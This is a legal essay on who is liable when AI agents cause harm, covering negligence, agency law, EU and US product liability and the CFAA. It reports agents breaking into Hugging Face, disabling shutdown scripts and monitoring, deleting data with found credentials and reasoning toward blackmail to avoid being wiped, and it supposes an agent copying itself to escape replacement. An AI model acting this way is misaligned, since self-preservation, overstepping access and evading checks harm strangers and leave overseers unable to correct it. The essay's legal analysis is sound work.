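where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could stop its agents from editing their own safety checks for $50,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of accidents costing $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, and leaving out the lock is not careless. If a year of bad news about agents raises a reasonable estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $200,000, and leaving it out is careless. The agent and the lock are the same as before. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows why news about other companies' agents can change what a developer has to do about its own.

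The loss must also be of a foreseeable type, and much depends on how a court describes that type. In a 1963 British case, workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable. Two years earlier, judges in London had heard an appeal about oil that leaked from a ship into Sydney harbour, caught fire and destroyed a wharf. They found that the ship's operators could have expected the oil to foul the wharf but not to burn it, so the operators were not liable in negligence for the fire.

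To show that her loss was foreseeable, the retired teacher will describe it broadly, since plenty of people had predicted that an agent might enter a computer it had no right to use and do damage there. The defendants will prefer a narrower description, since nobody could have predicted that a ticketing agent would delete its ownership check and wipe her photographs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the broad argument against OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

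### How earlier incidents count as notice

Lawyers call information that should put someone on guard "notice". By the end of 2026 there was notice of almost every step in the teacher's accident.

| Date | What became known | What it makes easier to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro warned that a chess robot might break into other machines to get computing power. | An agent with a harmless task may take machines nobody gave it. |
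| 2025 | In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. | An agent may edit software that restrains it. |
| April 2026 | The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with a token it had found. | An agent may use a stray credential and destroy data. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. | The victim may be a stranger. |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. | An agent may remove a check on its own conduct. |

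The October report comes from Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

A theoretical warning from 2008 would probably not persuade a jury by itself, but a developer's own test of the model it later sold might be decisive. In its defense, a developer could cite OpenAI's finding that attacks were far rarer with the instructions and software used in its public products, and argue that misconduct in a laboratory is weak evidence of how the product on sale behaves.

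Very general warnings are weak evidence that a developer had notice of a particular harm. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes company leaders on bioweapons and the end of the world. Those statements are poor notice that a system might wipe a disk, just as the risk of fouling a wharf was poor notice that it might burn. The complaint's list of recent incidents is more relevant. It includes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

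Notice also depends on who the defendant is. The developer can hardly claim to have been unaware of incidents in its own industry, but the ticket company might reasonably have believed that the product it bought was safer than an experimental model with its safeguards turned off, particularly if the developer said so.

One drawback of civil liability is that companies create evidence against themselves when they test their models and publish the results. A company can't safely skip testing, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, and a reasonable developer would have tested. But it might record less of what it finds. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but the rules don't extend this protection to tests done before the accident.

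### Would the precaution have worked?

The teacher must also prove that the carelessness caused her loss. The ticket company may have been careless if it put no spending limit on the card, but a limit would not have saved her disk, because the agent got into her machine with a password. Keeping the agent away from old files would have saved it.

Omohundro's argument helps the teacher show that the harm was foreseeable, but he also thought that a very capable system would find its way around any lock on its source code. The developer could therefore argue that a lock would have made no difference. The teacher's lawyers should then argue for a different precaution, such as limiting the agent to an approved list of machines, enforced by the cloud provider. If no precaution would have worked, they can argue that releasing the agent was careless in the first place, and few juries would like a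 developer's argument that its product was too dangerous to control.

### Employee, animal or tool

A negligence claim requires the teacher to find a human mistake. She could avoid having to find one if a court attributed the agent's conduct directly to one of the companies, as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer.

An employer may have to pay for something it expressly forbade if the employee did it in the course of his work. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers obstructed and damaged a rival's bus, although the company had forbidden this in writing. The driver was still doing his job, though badly, and the ticket agent seems to be in a very similar position.

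The agent might instead wipe the teacher's disk to store a copy of itself, after reading an email saying that the ticket company will replace it on Monday. An employer is not usually liable when an employee goes off on what English judges call "a frolic of his own". In American agency law, an act generally falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

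On Omohundro's account, an agent that copies itself would usually not be on a frolic, because the copy is meant to keep the ticket site running, even if the people who run the site don't want it. To prove a frolic, the company would need evidence that the agent had given up on the task and was acting for some other end. The obvious evidence is the agent's written reasoning, but that may not show what caused the action.

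Some courts care less about the employee's purpose than about whether the business created the risk. In 1968 an American appeals court held the government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship, opened the valves of the dry dock that held it. The judges thought that damage by sailors coming back drunk was a predictable part of keeping a ship in dock, even though this sailor was not serving any purpose of the Coast Guard. If self-preservation is a drive in Omohundro's sense, it is a similarly predictable part of using agents. Better evidence for the drive would therefore weaken the argument that acting on it was a frolic.

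The comparison with employees has limits. An employer is not normally liable for the actions of someone who left months ago, so the comparison would be little help if the copy harmed somebody long after the ticket company had cancelled its licence. It is also unclear which company is the employer, since the ticket company gives the orders but the developer trained the system. Above all, a court would have to extend the doctrine to an agent that is not a legal person.

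Animals, like AI systems, are not legal persons, but under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is liable for a bite without proof of carelessness if he knew that particular dog was dangerous. If an AI model causes harm, an earlier test in which the same model broke into other computers would be rather like an earlier bite. The test would even be better evidence, because it applies to every copy of the model, and thousands of customers may be running copies, whereas a bite is evidence about only one dog. Self-modification weakens the comparison, since the developer can argue that the version with the bad record no longer exists.

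Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, prefers to compare agents with tools. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that at an event on 25 September 2026 Ferguson criticised humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to protect companies from liability for results they had caused. He argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody wonders what should happen to the tool. He thought existing law should be applied first, before Congress wrote anything new.

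Ferguson had earlier dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He did not think a developer should be liable merely because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are consistent if liability depends on whether someone outside the company chose the harm.

His comparison works well when someone has given an agent a harmful instruction, but nobody told the ticket agent to wipe a disk, and a hammer does not take on new tasks by itself. When an ordinary tool does something its user did not intend, the user is liable if he was careless with it, and otherwise the victim's claim is against the maker. Under this comparison, the teacher is therefore left with negligence or product liability.

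The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the evaluator whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and agents that acted outside their test environments. He adds that the agency can enforce safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. Neither the investigation nor such enforcement would necessarily compensate the teacher.

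### The defence that the AI did it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) limits the defenses available in civil cases to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Since January 2026, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which now contains the rule, still lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The ticket company could argue that no reasonable ticket seller would have expected this, or that the web designer should not have left passwords unsecured. The teacher still has to prove negligence or some other claim, because the statute removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

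Lawyers will probably dispute what counts as arguing that the AI did it by itself, which the statute forbids. A developer might argue that the agent's rewrite was so unforeseeable that it broke the chain of causation between the release and the loss. The statute permits arguments about causation, but this one is very close to the forbidden defense. A sensible reading would let the developer show what people could have known and prevented, but not rely on the agent's independence alone.

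A pending lawsuit already relies on the statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, in breach of California's computer crime law, and cites the new statute to preempt the defense that the agents did it. The statute doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST still has to prove what people at the company knew.

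LASST was not the victim, so it must also show an injury of its own. It says its staff took dozens of hours away from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's suit rests partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could also support the accusation that OpenAI ignored a foreseeable danger, since it suggests the danger was widely known.

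LASST, the state and the four advocacy groups are not seeking damages for a victim, so they may establish that AI companies broke the law without settling what someone like the teacher could recover. A California court has agreed to coordinate the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but those cases involve a chatbot rather than an agent that breaks into computers.

### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

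The Trump administration also trusts existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it would work better than new rules. But she found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent, partly because developers and users both shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

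In negligence, each defendant answers for its own decisions. The developer let the agent edit its own checks and decided what to tell customers about that. The ticket company gave the agent access to all of the company's old files and had nobody watching it on the busiest night of the year. The ticket company bears more of the blame if the manual warned customers to keep passwords away from the agent, and the developer bears more if it advertised the agent as safe to leave alone overnight.

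Suppose the teacher loses $30,000, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer ($15,000), 30% on the ticket company ($9,000) and 20% on the web designer ($6,000). If liability is "joint and several", she can collect the full $30,000 from the developer, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. If each defendant owes only its own share and the designer is broke, she is left $6,000 short. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as a data recovery bill, but limits each defendant to its own share of losses such as distress. The developer and the ticket company can agree in their contract who will finally bear the cost, but they can't sign away the claim of someone who was not a party to it.

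Each company can blame the other for the agent's rewrite, so it is more useful to find out who could have prevented it. That is mainly the developer, unless the ticket company switched on a self-improvement feature after reading what the feature did.

### Product liability in the European Union

The teacher's position would be stronger in some ways if she lived in the European Union. Under the EU's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products*, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Rules from 1985 still govern older products.

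Software is a product under the new directive, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Omohundro's drives fit the preamble's description of unexpected behaviour well.

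A warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe. A developer who warns the ticket company that its agent sometimes wipes strangers' disks would, unlike Sparrow's programmers, remain responsible, at least as far as the teacher is concerned.

Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within their control. A maker that can still send out updates keeps control. Most developers of commercial agents can do so, so they would probably fail if they argued that a safety check was in place on the day of sale.

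Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Removing the ownership check clearly increases the risk. If the developer had foreseen such a change, the modification might not be substantial, but the teacher would have excellent evidence that the agent was unsafe when it went on sale. Otherwise, it might be substantial, but the developer would still be liable while it kept control of the agent.

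The position changes if the ticket company runs the agent on its own servers and has cut off the developer's updates. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the liability of a manufacturer. But this agent modified itself, and it is neither a natural nor a legal person. The developer could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, which would leave no one liable as the modified version's manufacturer. The teacher's best answer is that the defect was the agent's ability to delete its safety checks, which it had on the day of sale. The preamble supports this argument, although preambles guide courts without binding them.

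Under the directive, continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification, in which case the changed product is treated as entering the market when the change happens. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 and rewrote itself the following March might therefore come under the new rules, although its original version would not.

The teacher knows nothing about how the agent works. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, in a form she can understand. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer refuses, or if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her loss if such defects typically cause that kind of loss.

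If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

**Undiscoverable defects.** A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying that its engineers hadn't read the research. If the developer can still update its agent after the sale, the product remains in its control, and later discoveries count too. As in negligence, the parties would argue over how broadly to describe the defect. Researchers knew by 2025 that models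 could tamper with software that restrained them, but perhaps nobody could have found the particular sequence of edits that this agent made. Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it.

Despite these advantages, the teacher might not recover much. The directive covers the destruction of private data but not of data that she also uses for work, so her tutoring records are excluded. She can claim the cost of restoring the photographs, but if they can't be restored, she can claim for their sentimental value only where national law allows it. If she had a free backup, she may have no material loss.

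Companies can't claim for themselves under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face even if a similar attack happened in Europe. Most of the July agents also ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had not put on the market.

### The withdrawn directive and the American bill

The European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims sue people who used AI carelessly as well as those who made it, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The teacher's claim against the ticket company, which used the agent but did not make it, would therefore depend on her own country's negligence law, as would any claim for her tutoring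 records.

American courts have not settled whether AI is a product or a service, and strict product liability generally does not cover services. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses the leading case, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son, a user of Character AI's chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the app's design to go ahead, distinguishing them from claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The teacher might have an easier time on this point because erasing a disk expresses no ideas.

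The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle the question by making AI systems products under federal law. One of its sponsors, Josh Hawley, compared them to a defective toy car in a statement from his office (2025). Several of its provisions bear on self-modifying agents:

- A system's "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not disown behaviour because nobody had programmed it.
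- A "substantial modification" means a deliberate change by a deployer. The ticket agent's own rewrite would not count, so it would not excuse the developer.
- Financial injury counts as harm, which would cover the teacher's lost tutoring income.

The bill is weaker than the European directive when a product changes after release. A claimant alleging a design defect must generally show that a reasonable alternative design was available when the product was sold, and strict liability also depends on the product's condition at that time. The developer would argue that the ownership check worked perfectly on the day of sale. The teacher would have to reply, as in Europe, that the agent could already remove the check that day.

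The bill would also limit the liability of the ticket company, which is the deployer. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss it from the case on request, as long as the developer is before the court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the court can hold the deployer liable in its place. This protects the teacher from being left with a defendant who can't pay, but a deployer whose developer has ample money would have little reason under the bill to monitor its agent.

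The AI LEAD Act is still in committee, according to PolicySoup. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### Successors, open models and harm without a defect

If a developer has its AI write the next model and then sells that model under the developer's own name, the developer is fairly clearly the manufacturer under the directive. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has a product designed for it, whether or not a person did the designing.

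Liability is harder to assign if the agent at the ticket company writes a smaller successor to run on the rented machines, and the successor wipes the disk. The developer will say that it never made or sold this program. The directive also treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so the ticket company might be the manufacturer of software it did not know existed. The American bill has much the same result, because a person who "owns" an AI system can be its developer. Holding the ticket company liable seems unfair if it had no way to prevent what happened. It would make more sense to hold liable whoever allowed the first agent to build successors, since that was the last decision a person made. Negligence law can cover that decision, but neither the directive nor the bill contains such a rule.

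Openly released models raise a different problem because the original developer can't recall or update the copies. Suppose a university publishes a model for free, an anonymous volunteer removes its safeguards, and the ticket company downloads the result. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the university is not liable under it. The volunteer may not be either, and can't be found in any case. If a business had built the model into an agent and sold it, that business would be liable as the manufacturer. But the ticket company only used the model, so the teacher may have only a negligence claim against it. She would have a good argument that it was careless to run an altered model from an unknown source on a live site. The American bill would help her more, because it could make the ticket company liable in place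 of a developer who can't be held to account.

The teacher may find it hardest to recover her losses when the agent works properly. Suppose it keeps its ownership check, uses no stolen password and rents every spare machine the cloud provider has. The provider runs short of capacity, the teacher's machine shuts down and she loses a week's tutoring. The agent was efficient and acquired resources, as Omohundro predicted, but it acted lawfully and within its instructions. She would struggle to show that the agent was defective or that the developer or the ticket company was careless. She might have a claim under her contract with the provider. Otherwise she would bear the loss, unless the law made someone pay without fault or defect, as it sometimes does for people who use explosives.

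## Criminal law and the problem of intent

Legislatures sometimes make people pay for harm they took care to avoid, but they seldom let courts imprison anyone for it. In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Joseph Morissette, who had collected rusty bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them as scrap for $84. Morissette said he had thought the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider this. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have, because taking something you honestly believe is abandoned is not theft.

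A conviction condemns a person as well as punishing him, and it seems unfair to condemn someone for a wrong he did not choose. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter people who don't realise what they are doing.

American criminal codes commonly distinguish four mental states. A man who throws a brick off a roof to hit his neighbour acts with purpose. If he only wants to clear the roof but sees the neighbour standing directly below, he acts with knowledge. If he knows that people often walk past and throws the brick without looking, he is reckless. If it never occurs to him that anyone might be below, though it should, he is negligent.

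Some crimes do not require proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but not that he had meant any harm. His fine was $250. Congress could write a similar offence for the heads of AI companies, but the main hacking statute requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally.

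### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, protects practically any computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences might apply if an AI agent breaks into one.

| Provision of section 1030 | What the defendant must do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The defendant obtains information from it. |
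| (a)(4) | Knowingly access a computer without authorisation, intending to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and the defendant gets something of value. |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program or command | The defendant intentionally causes damage. |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The defendant recklessly causes damage. |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss result, whatever the defendant thought about them. |

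The July attack on Hugging Face has most of the elements of the first offence. The agents got in with login details they had no right to use, and they copied private data. The missing element is a person who intentionally gained access. According to Johnson, Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI linked its tests to the break-in only after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

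Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B) offers a way around this problem. They say that OpenAI told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turned off its safeguards and left it with a restricted link to the outside world, and that a prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

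That may well describe recklessness about damage. But the same provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. OpenAI told its agents to break into software inside the test, but that was not an instruction to break into anything outside it.

Cohen and colleagues also cite two court decisions. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, the programmer whose worm spread through the early internet faster than he expected. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended to damage them. In 2021, a Georgia court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. Both decisions make it harder for a company to excuse itself by saying the damage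 was an accident. But Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update. Neither decision covers a company that did not mean its software to enter the victim's computer at all.

The statute can apply to AI agents when a company wants them to act as they do. In March 2026, a federal court used it to stop the AI company Perplexity from deploying a browser agent to help Amazon's users shop (Wu, 2026). That was a civil case, and Perplexity had released the agent for this kind of task, so nobody had to establish whether the software itself intended to visit Amazon.

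### The disagreement among lawyers

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. He said amending it might not help, because such laws are supposed to apply to any technology. Raj, the former Justice Department official who thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies was trying to break in.

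Zweiback, the former cybercrime prosecutor, was more willing to consider a case. If an agent escapes from reckless testing and does substantial damage, he said, the department has to decide whether to make an example of the company. Part of the difference is that Raj is asking whether anyone intended the break-in, while Zweiback is asking whether the testing was bad enough to deserve prosecution. Even if it was, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent under the current CFAA.

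Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who made the comparison with an "OpenAI employee", told the same Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because Congress wrote that standard for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw some place for criminal law but put more trust in state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. His comparison is best read as a criticism of the statute. If a report of an accident would become a confession once the software in it was replaced with an employee, the same conduct escapes punishment only because software carried it out.

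Ohm also wanted Congress to let people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The statute already allows some civil suits, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could use them. But the victim has to show a violation, which raises most of the same difficulty about intent. The subsection that allows these suits also rules out suits over "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A plaintiff who claims that OpenAI built or contained its agents carelessly would do better to sue for ordinary negligence.

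Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. His warning is too pessimistic about careless companies, because victims can sue them for negligence. But if the developer was careful, there may be no one to hold liable, and in many cases no one could be held criminally liable even if the developer was careless.

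The same difficulty arises with crimes other than hacking. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Giving police false information is generally a crime only if the person knows it is false. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the agent sent it, nobody there knew it was false.

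### When an accident keeps happening

Elimu Kajunju, the AI governance lawyer who thought only the first company could plead ignorance, went further than most when he told Johnson that after several such hacks, another would be "at a minimum knowing".

There is something to this when a company runs enough agents. Suppose a developer starts 20,000 of them, and each has one chance in 2,000 of getting out and entering someone else's computer. These figures are invented, but with them the developer should expect ten break-ins, and the chance of none at all is

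(1 − 1/2,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. Criminal codes often say that a person knowingly causes a result if he is practically certain it will follow, and this developer is practically certain.

Courts have been reluctant to reason this way, with good cause. A firm that builds hundreds of tower blocks can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die on one of its sites, but nobody thinks its directors knowingly killed him. The firm takes precautions, the buildings are useful, and the directors don't know which worker will die or when. Lawyers therefore tend to treat such statistical certainty as a question of recklessness and ask whether the risk was justified. Kajunju's argument is strong evidence that a second or third company knew the risk, but weaker evidence that anyone knew of a particular break-in, which is what Justice Department policy seems to require.

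The answer would be different if someone had discovered the attack while it was still going on. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen on 11 July that agents were inside Hugging Face, and had left them running overnight because the results were interesting. She would have known the facts that made the access unauthorised, and would have let it continue from computers she could switch off. A prosecutor would probably still have to argue that she had a duty to stop it, but that is much easier to argue when her own company had created the danger.

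A civil court order could also make a repeat break-in more legally serious. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the nonprofit LASST is suing under California's computer-access law for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. If LASST wins the injunction, the next break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court. American courts generally do not require proof of intent for civil contempt, although a company that had taken all reasonable steps to obey would have a decent defence.

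### Whom the authorities want to pursue

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should focus its resources on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered and distributed. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law. At the time of Tucker's report, the FBI had not announced any investigation into the break-ins.

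Neither of Patel's examples covers the July attack, because OpenAI did not build its agents to commit crimes and no criminal took and changed them. Under his stated priorities, the FBI is unlikely to pursue a developer whose agents harm strangers by accident, however careless the developer was.

In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think that the order and the summer's incidents create criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated, because a president can ask prosecutors to bring more cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but can't remove its requirement of intent.

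### Hallevy's three routes to conviction

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways to apply criminal law to AI. He drew each from rules that courts already apply to people.

The first treats the AI as an innocent instrument. If a burglar sends a six-year-old through a window to fetch a purse, the burglar, not the child, is guilty of theft. Likewise, someone who programs a robot to burn down a factory at night is an arsonist. Federal law has a similar rule, punishing anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be an offence if he did it himself. This approach works well for the people Patel wants to pursue. Hallevy himself thought it unsuitable where an AI draws on its own accumulated experience to commit an offence that nobody designed it to commit. It fails in OpenAI's case because nobody there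 wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

The second covers offences that are a natural and probable consequence of what someone did with the AI. Hallevy imagines an automatic pilot programmed to protect a mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the software treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. Nobody programmed the software to harm the pilot, which makes this the kind of behaviour Omohundro had predicted.

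Hallevy applies this route in two situations. If the programmers were negligent, he would convict them only of offences for which negligence is enough. If they set out to commit one crime through the AI and it also committed another, he would hold them responsible for both. For example, a man who tells an agent to guess his rival's email password might also be liable if it then wipes servers. This second use is controversial even for human accomplices, and many American states have limited or rejected it.

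Neither version applies to OpenAI. A lawful test of hacking ability is not a first crime from which a second could follow, and the CFAA has no offence of negligent access. Criminal law has a much larger gap for harm to data than for harm to people. Most states punish some reckless or grossly negligent killings. If an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room, to use Senator Hawley's example, and a patient died, a prosecutor could charge whoever ran the agent without proving that anyone meant it to touch a hospital.

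Hallevy's third route is to convict the AI directly. He argues that a crime requires an act and a mental state, and that an AI can have both. He defines knowledge as the ability to take in and understand facts, and intent as aiming for something to happen. Some of the July agents would probably meet these definitions. They knew the login details were not theirs, recognised that the attack was outside their task, and aimed to find out how the scorer worked.

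The obstacle to holding an AI directly liable is that it is not a legal person. A court would almost certainly not read the CFAA's definition of a person to include an AI. The definition ends with the words "legal or other entity", which a prosecutor might try to stretch, but everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation. Hallevy thought a programmer and an AI could both be guilty of the same offence, so he did not intend direct liability to excuse people.

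### Recklessness and the company's own fault

If nobody at the company intended the break-in, prosecutors might look for an offence that requires only recklessness. Under the usual American definition, a defendant is reckless if he knowingly ignores a substantial risk that he has no good reason to take, and if doing so falls far short of how a law-abiding person would act.

The July case has evidence on both sides. OpenAI had two months of warnings before it restarted the tests, but it had meant the environment to be sealed and had fixed the weakness it found.

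Much therefore depends on what particular people understood. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) describes the state's case as one of missed warnings. A manager who misses a warning is negligent, whereas one who understands it and carries on is reckless. The state's allegation that OpenAI ignored signs of escape is closer to recklessness, and the state would need emails or witnesses to prove it.

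Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they made each decision to reduce safeguards, what containment they relied on, and who approved it. This is sensible advice, though such a record could help either side. It may show that the company had good reasons for taking the risk, but it also proves that somebody knew about it.

Even if a prosecutor can prove recklessness, she still needs an offense that covers the conduct. Many states make it a crime to recklessly put others at risk of death or serious injury, but those laws would not cover copying a dataset.

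A company can itself be guilty of a crime if an employee commits an offence in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railroad's illegal discounts. The rule requires a guilty employee, so the question is again whether anyone on OpenAI's staff had the required intent. A court could avoid that question by counting the AI agent as an employee and attributing the agent's intent to the company, but no American court has done this.

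In 1987, a bank was prosecuted for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court held that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. At OpenAI, different people dealt with the warnings in May, June and July, and together they may have known far more about the danger than any one of them did. Combining their knowledge would show that the company knew the agents were hard to contain, but not that it knew of the break-in at Hugging Face, because no employee knew any part of that. Courts have also been more reluctant to piece together a company's intent in this way.

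Australia has a broader rule. Under its federal criminal code, prosecutors can prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. This has some practical interest because OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had hacked an Australian government website. A jury might well decide that a laboratory which kept restarting its tests had a culture that tolerated lawbreaking. But the code still requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company carried out the forbidden act, and "agent" here means a person who acts for the company, not a piece of software.

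### Whether written reasoning proves intent

A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI had intent in order to convict it directly or to attribute its intent to a company. Salib thinks the blackmail experiments provide evidence of a kind that courts already use. In one run, the researchers told GPT-4.5 that its reasoning was private. It wrote there that it had to act at once to stop the executive from wiping it, and that its best move was to use his personal situation. It then weighed the risk of behaving unethically against the threat to its existence, and drafted the blackmail email. Salib argues that if a human blackmailer had written this, "any legal factfinder would call it intent, not error".

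Salib claims that the threat of replacement, and what the model could gain by removing it, explain the behaviour better than anything else. He doesn't claim that the models have experiences or "true" intentions, and he acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted.

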